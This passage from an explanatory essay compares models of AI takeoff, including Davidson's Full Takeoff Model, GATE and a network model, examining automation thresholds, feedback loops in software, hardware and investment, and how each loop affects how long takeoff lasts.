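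Hardware research provides two thirds of the total. According to the summary, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods. With the values above, that ratio is five, while the ratio between hardware research and other research is ten.

Automation also has a large effect before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that AI doing 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the long-run growth of output. At 8% the terms add up to 0.6, and all the rounds of feedback together multiply an outside improvement by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, which is roughly in line with that doubling. At 12% the terms add up to 0.9 and the multiple is 10, so each extra percentage point of automation raises the multiple by more than the last.

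The 13% condition counts the tasks that AI actually does in every sector, including physical work, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 10% of tasks that AI is able to do when GATE starts in 2025. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output.

### What a model loses by leaving out a term

Models that hold the supply of chips fixed, or take it from a trend, keep only the software term. With βS at about 1, their results depend on whether r is slightly above or below the threshold. Adding the other loops largely removes this sensitivity. With r at 0.95, AI would need to do only a little over 1% of hardware research tasks to make up the difference.

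Software is also likely to be the first field in which AI does all the research. Once the software term is near 1, small amounts of automation elsewhere determine the outcome. The paper's simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all of software research and 5% of everything else, and in that case the terms add up to about 1.3.

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI does research on software and hardware and produces goods, but Davidson set the growth of all other technology in advance. Leaving out other research raises the threshold only from 13% to 14%, while leaving AI out of hardware research would raise it to 40%. GATE does not fit into the table because money drives research in that model and AI labour has no direct effect on it.

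Leaving out goods and services raises the threshold by only two percentage points, but if AI and robots do all production, fY alone reaches 1 because machines can build more machines. Growth is then fast and steady, and any improvement in technology makes it accelerate, as in the chip production loop. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economic literature on AI that can do nearly all work, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The condition gives the same result for software research and other research, but not for hardware research, and only because hardware's r is so high.

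### A condition for AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues build on the same mathematics but look more closely at what makes AI capable. In their version, capability depends on software efficiency, computation for training and data. Software progress depends on people, AI capability, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Output pays for all the computation and data, and these grow in proportion to it. Progress accelerates if three channels add up to more than 1:

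s_C × c_A + y × (c_T + c_D) + y × c_A × (s_E + s_K) > 1

Here c_A, c_T and c_D are the percentage gains in capability from 1% more software efficiency, training computation and data. The long-run gains in software efficiency from 1% more capability, computation for experiments and computation for AI researchers are s_C, s_E and s_K. The gain in output from 1% more capability is y. (These letters replace the paper's longer notation for the same quantities.)

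The first channel is the software loop. In the second, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output buys more training computation and data, which make AI more capable. This channel does not pass through software, so it could in principle accelerate AI progress even if nobody found a better algorithm. In the third, the extra output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the software. If AI capability has no effect on output, y is 0 and only the software loop remains.

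Cunningham's group calibrate only the software loop to data, for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their comparison of a 15% threshold with an observed 9% therefore leaves out two of the three channels. This omission is reasonable for judging whether AI progress will take off within a few months. It matters more over several years, because slow loops still affect whether progress eventually accelerates.

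How much it matters depends on y, and y depends on whose output one means. Suppose capability is measured in effective compute, so that software and training computation affect it equally (c_A = c_T = 1), and set data aside. Suppose also that r is 1 and computation accounts for two thirds of research spending, so s_E + s_K = 2/3. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, as the group's figures imply, the total exceeds 1 when y is above 0.24.

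For a single AI company, y is the extra revenue that more capable AI brings in. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year and AI companies' revenue about threefold. With software also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. If better AI caused all the revenue growth, y would be about 0.4 and the total about 1.3. With the lower estimate of 0.2 for the software loop, the total would be about 0.9.

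This probably overstates y. Some revenue growth comes from customers gradually adopting existing models, and a company that buys many more chips may push up their price. In the other direction, investors fund most of the spending, so a capable new model can raise a company's budget long before it raises revenue. Still, the calculation suggests that, at company scale, the channels missing from the calibration could be as large as the one it includes.

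For the whole economy, y is tiny so far. Cunningham's group cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year in the meantime, y is about 0.001. At that value, leaving out the economic loops makes no difference. The network model's goods and services term would matter only if AI did far more of the economy's work than these executives expect.

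The three channels also leave out hardware research, the largest term in the network model. In these channels, money buys more chips, but AI does not make the chips better. Cunningham and colleagues list hardware as an extension for future work. The network condition has no separate terms for data or for the computation that experiments use.

### Tasks that cannot replace one another

The 13% threshold depends on an assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each task keeps a constant weight in the total however much of the other tasks gets done. If AI does 20% of tasks, 1% more AI labour always raises the total by 0.2%, even when AI labour has already grown a thousandfold, so the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck.

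If tasks complement one another, the weight of the automated tasks falls as AI labour becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, but leave them out of both their 13% figure and their six-year simulation.

Suppose ρ is −0.5, Davidson's best guess for the Full Takeoff Model. Suppose also that AI does 20% of tasks in every sector and at first does as much work on each of them as people do on each of theirs. The terms then add up to 1.5, well above the threshold.

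| Growth in AI labour since the start | Weight of automated tasks if AI still does 20% | Total of the terms | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the total at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 0.55 | 35% |
| 100-fold | 2% | 0.2 | 54% |
| 1,000-fold | 1% | 0.06 | 71% |

If AI takes over no new tasks, the total falls below 1 by the time AI labour has tripled, so growth speeds up briefly and then settles down. If AI keeps taking over tasks as fast as the last column requires, growth stays explosive. Davidson and colleagues also find, in their extended model, that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of new tasks is fast enough.

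*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives when the software loop makes progress accelerate, with outside inputs fixed. As technology improves, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates. One is the growth of effective compute, and the other is the rate at which the shrinking share of human-only tasks relaxes the constraint on research. The second rate is μ/(1 − σ), where μ measures how fast that share shrinks as technology improves and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Progress accelerates if r times the slower rate is above 1.

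A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of 2/3, so the second rate is 3μ. With r at 1, μ must be above 1/3, which means each tenfold improvement in software must cut the share of tasks that only people can do by more than half. Automating tasks faster than that helps only until effective compute becomes the limit.

Nobody has measured μ, and the condition also has to keep holding. If AI learned 95% of research tasks and then stopped learning new ones, the human-only share would stop shrinking and the acceleration would end, however quickly AI had learned the first 95%. With bottlenecks, acceleration depends less on whether AI has passed 13% of tasks than on whether its share keeps rising fast enough. Fully automating a sector avoids this problem within that sector. If AI does all software research, the software term stays at r regardless of the weights in other sectors.

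### The estimates for software and hardware

The r of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish corresponds to a β of 1.2. Using 1.2 instead of 1 for β hardly changes the threshold for automation everywhere, which stays between 13% and 14%. Across the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for r, the threshold varies only from about 10% to 14%.

Whether automating software research alone leads to an explosion depends on the returns to that research. If the returns are 0.83, even automating all of it does not lead to an explosion. If they are 3.6, automating 28% of the tasks is enough. Dividing Stockfish's average growth rates gives returns of 2.4, which raises the threshold to 42%.

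A more serious problem for the software term is that experiments need computation. If researchers have a weight of only one third in software research, as Ho and Whitfill assume, and better software does not make experiments cheaper, full automation contributes about 0.33 instead of 1. AI doing 5% of tasks elsewhere adds another 0.33. Having more and better chips also allows more experiments, which adds about 0.2. The total is close to 0.9, just under the threshold, compared with 1.3 in the same scenario without this bottleneck.

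The threshold for automation everywhere is most sensitive to errors in the hardware estimate. If r for hardware is 3 instead of 5, because AI supplies the thinking but not the laboratory equipment, that threshold rises from 13% to 18%, and the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20% to 33%.

The hardware term would also shrink as chips approached their physical limits. Once it reached zero, the remaining terms could add up to at most 2.5, and AI would have to do 40% of the tasks everywhere else for growth to keep accelerating.

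## How adding or removing a loop changes the length of takeoff

A forecaster can use the previous section's threshold to judge whether progress would accelerate, but not how long takeoff would last. Modellers estimate the length by running their equations forward. To see how a loop affects it, they can compare models that contain different loops, or run one model with and without the loop. The second comparison is better evidence because only the loop changes.

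### The lengths that different models give

| Model | Loops closed | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Software, chip technology, part of investment | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | About 3 years (medians of 2.9 and 3.6) |
| GATE | Investment | 2025, when AI can do about 10% of all tasks | AI can do all tasks, including physical ones | Results given as growth rates at each stage of automation |
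| Davidson and Houlden | Software | AI does all AI research, with chips fixed | Software approaches its limits | No 20%-to-100% length, because AI already does all AI research at the start |
| AI Futures Project | Software | AI can do the coding in AI research | AI is far more capable than human experts | No 20%-to-100% length, because the start is a skill and not a share of tasks |
| 2026 network model | Software, chip technology, investment | AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | Output becomes infinite in the equations | Within 6 years |

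Davidson reports a median takeoff length of 2.9 years for the Full Takeoff Model, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6. Both medians use the same definition and leave out simulations in which full automation comes after 2100. The inputs were probably slightly different, because *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also puts the median date of full automation at 2045, compared with Davidson's 2043. The gap between the medians is small compared with the spread of Davidson's simulations, in which a tenth of the takeoffs last under 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5.

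None of the other rows measures the same thing. The network model's six years are hard to compare with the three years in Davidson's model because the network model's simulation starts with software research fully automated, which in Davidson's model would happen late in takeoff, and ends at infinite output, far beyond AI that can do every cognitive task. The network model is also slower for a reason unrelated to which loops it contains. Its AI does only 5% of the tasks outside software research throughout those six years, while in Davidson's model AI's share of tasks keeps rising.

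The software-only models begin at about the point where Davidson's takeoff ends. He expects AI to go from being able to do every cognitive task to greatly surpassing people at all of them in less than a year, with the first doubling of software efficiency in that period taking a month or less. One forecast can therefore include a three-year takeoff followed by a software explosion lasting under a year. The two periods would overlap somewhat if AI took over AI research before other work.

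GATE has a takeoff in the ordinary sense, but the length of that takeoff is a poor guide to the effect of the model's loop. Its default settings put 5.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, that difference alone would add more than two years to takeoff. Epoch AI also warns in the documentation that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative results, and that the software that finds the planner's best plan can fail for some settings. Potlogea and Ho think the default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true.

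Changing the starting point can make the measured takeoff nearly half as long again, even within one set of simulations and with no change to the model's loops. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks was 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for software and hardware research alone. The research figure is higher because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier.

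### Runs with a loop switched off

The clearest evidence that adding a loop shortens takeoff comes from Davidson's model, where adding AI automation to human investment cuts the length of takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. The average pace rises from about 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

He also made a simpler estimate without AI automation. In that version, rising budgets and human research at first raise the effective compute of the largest training run by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The pace falls to 0.4 once companies can no longer devote a growing share of the world's chips to one run, and takeoff lasts about eight years. The full model without feedback loops gives 12 years because it includes further bottlenecks.

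In the full model, the loops save seven years. Comparing the simple eight-year estimate with the full model's five years would wrongly suggest that they save only three. Comparisons between different models can lead to the same error, and those models usually differ in many more ways than these two versions do.

Davidson notes that a toy model of automation gives results very similar to the full model's. The formula from the section on his model can be used for a rough check. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and that automating a share x of tasks multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − x), the smallest gain in his formula. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast at the start, twice as fast at 50% and five times as fast at 80%. The whole crossing takes 40% as long as it would without automation, which is the same 2.5-fold reduction.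 The match is exact partly by luck, because automation speeds up research more than it speeds up spending on chips, and the smallest gain leaves out the contribution of extra copies of an AI.

These comparisons switch off all the loops together. A rough split between the research loops is possible with figures from *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides that uses Davidson's framework. They divide the growth in effective compute for the largest training run into three parts, in orders of magnitude a year:

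| Source of growth | Last decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In the slides, chips and algorithms improve twice as fast because AI speeds up research. Spending slows because companies run into limits on their budgets and on the world's supply of chips. The median gap in the slides is 3.5 orders of magnitude, so at 1.3 orders of magnitude per year, takeoff lasts about 2.7 years.

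Suppose AI speeds up only one kind of research. If algorithms keep improving at 0.4 while AI speeds up chip research, the total is 0.9 and takeoff lasts 3.9 years, so removing the software loop adds about 1.2 years. If chips keep improving at 0.1 while AI speeds up algorithm research, takeoff lasts 2.9 years, so removing the chip technology loop adds only about 0.2 years. Without either speed-up, takeoff lasts 4.4 years.

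These are averages based on judgement, and they treat each source of growth as separate. In the Full Takeoff Model, better chips also run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms, so removing the chip loop would also remove part of the gain credited to algorithms. The slides also start from a faster pace of algorithmic progress than Davidson's model, which assumes a doubling every two and a half years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. This is one reason their takeoff without AI research is so much shorter than 12 years.

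Changing one input at a time is a weaker test than removing a loop, but it covers more of the model. Davidson moved each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The two inputs with the most effect on takeoff belong to no loop. They are the effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, and the size of the gap between that and AI that can do 20% of tasks. The next four all affect how strongly AI speeds up research:

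1. the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel
2. the returns to software research
3. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
4. how much the tasks left to people hold research back

Last of the seven comes the amount of training that an AI can replace by thinking for longer.

The returns to hardware research are not among the seven, although hardware supplies two thirds of the total in the network model's condition. That condition concerns the long run, whereas in a takeoff of a few years, extra chip research has little time to add to decades of accumulated research, and new chips take time to replace old ones. Davidson's range for hardware returns may also have been narrower than his range for software returns.

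Lowering the training requirement, the first input on the list, can shorten takeoff about as much as a loop can. Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP for AI that can do every task, instead of 10^36, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. With a lower requirement, the remaining gap must be smaller, and companies reach it while they can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips they devote to one training run.

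If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff last longer but end sooner. AI can automate 20% of tasks with less training, so the research loops start earlier and have more time to run before full automation. Removing the loops would delay full automation by more than it would lengthen takeoff, because AI also speeds up research before takeoff formally begins.

In Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation of the network model, AI does 5% of the tasks outside software research. If it did none of them, their central values would leave the total at about 1, and growth would be steady and never reach infinity at a finite date. Hardware research contributes 0.25 of the roughly 0.33 that the other sectors add to the total. Without it, the total would be about 1.08, so growth would still be explosive but would take much longer to reach infinity. If r for software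 were well above 1, the same 5% would bring the date forward only modestly.

Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with the two settings that make the planner more cautious and a third that prevents people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. In that run, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, a rate that doubles output in about six years. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, a rate that doubles output in under four years.

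The weakened version still reaches growth above 30% a year at around full automation, so in GATE the investment loop seems to matter most in the early and middle part of takeoff. But these runs do not measure the effect of removing the loop. The third setting is unrelated to it, and the planner still invests heavily under the other two.

Burtsev's simulations with and without a loop differ far more than any of these, but he chose the loop strengths to illustrate his equations, while Davidson tried to base his on evidence.

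### A worked example

A small model with one loop helps show why the length of takeoff is so sensitive. Suppose takeoff requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is Davidson's best guess, and the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Software efficiency alone must then rise 10,000-fold. It initially triples each year, and its growth rate is proportional to efficiency^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the percentage change in the growth rate when efficiency rises by 1%.

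If ε is 0, growth stays at its starting rate and takeoff lasts ln(10,000)/ln(3), or 8.4 years. Otherwise the length in years is:

(1 − 10,000^(−ε)) / (ε × ln 3)

The table gives the years needed for each tenfold gain.

| ε | First tenfold | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| −0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 24 |

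When AI does all the research and researchers do not duplicate one another's work, ε equals 1 − 1/r. Davidson's estimate for software, an r of 1.25, then gives an ε of 0.2 and a takeoff of about 4 years. The estimate from the chess program Stockfish, an r of 0.83, gives an ε of −0.2 and a takeoff of about 24 years. Both published estimates have wide error bars.

Early progress would do little to show which estimate was right. After one year, software would be 3.5 times as efficient with ε at 0.2 and 2.7 times as efficient with ε at −0.2. Researchers' estimates of how fast software is improving now differ by more than that. Most of the difference in takeoff length comes from the last two orders of magnitude, which take about one year with ε at 0.2 and 17 years with ε at −0.2.

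The length of takeoff also depends on the starting speed. Tripling each year means doubling about every seven and a half months. If AI taking over research shortened the first doubling to one month, the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range, every number in the table would shrink by the same factor, and the three takeoffs would last about 6 months, 13 months and 3.2 years.

Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2 gives an ε of about 0.17. If the first doubling takes one month, a 10,000-fold gain then takes about seven months. Their own model is slower in one respect, because r falls as software approaches its limits. With r at 0.4, the bottom of their range, the same calculation gives tens of thousands of years. Long before then, some other source of progress, such as better or more numerous chips, would have taken over.

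### Why a takeoff that needs chips is slower

Now suppose that the stock of computation also begins doubling every year, after a two-year delay for new designs and factories. Takeoff still needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, but growth in both software and chips now counts toward that increase. In the third column, the extra chips only increase effective compute. In the fourth, they also run more AI researchers, which speeds up software research in proportion. Software starts by tripling each year in every case.

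| ε for software | Fixed chips | Chips double yearly from year two | New chips also run more AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 years | 3.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 0 | 8.4 years | 5.9 years | 4.2 years |
| −0.2 | 24 years | 8.0 years | 5.2 years |

Chip doubling is an assumption here, so it does not respond to improvements in AI. A closed chip loop would speed up as AI improved, which would shorten takeoff further. A longer delay would lengthen takeoff.

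Chips shorten takeoff in every row, and the effect is largest where software is weakest. With ε at −0.2, they shorten it by 16 to 19 years. With ε at 0.2, they shorten it by two to nine months, because software has already produced most of the growth by the time the new chips arrive in quantity. If the delay were four years, the takeoff with ε at 0.2 would finish before the delay ended.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software and chip technology to be less sudden than one driven by software alone, and one that also needs chip production to be the least sudden. This is consistent with the fact that adding a loop can only speed up progress, because, as they explain in a footnote, they are comparing different situations. If software alone is enough for an explosion, progress is already very fast when the chip loops start. An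 explosion that needs better chips occurs only if the software loop was too weak to cause one by itself, and it then has to wait for those chips.

Moving along a row of the table adds chips, which shortens every takeoff. But Davidson and his co-authors compare explosions in different rows. A software explosion is in the top row, where takeoff lasts 3.8 years with no new chips. A takeoff that needs the chips is in the bottom row, where it lasts at least 5.2 years even with their full benefit. The takeoff that needs chips is therefore slower, even though adding chips speeds up takeoff in both rows.

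The same effect can mislead someone who averages over possible takeoffs. Suppose ε is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, and a forecaster counts only takeoffs that finish within ten years. With fixed chips, only the takeoff with ε = 0.2 qualifies, at 3.8 years. With chips that double each year and do no research, both qualify, and the average is (3.6 + 8.0)/2, or 5.8 years. Adding the chips shortens both takeoffs but raises the average, because the slower one now finishes within ten years and is counted.

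Adding a chip loop to a software-only model should therefore make fast takeoffs slightly faster and turn some futures in which progress would have stalled into takeoffs lasting several years. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate a 50% chance of acceleration from software alone and a 75% chance from software and chip technology together. On those estimates, the second change would be common, because software alone would have failed to accelerate in about a third of the cases where the two together succeed.

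Training time limits how short a takeoff can be, whichever loops are present. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely because computation is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. They add that even very aggressive inputs to the Full Takeoff Model produce takeoffs of months. In Davidson's simulations, the fastest 1% of takeoffs last 0.3 years or less, about the time it takes to train one model. His equations leave out training delays, so these takeoffs are probably too fast, and adding a chip loop would barely shorten them.
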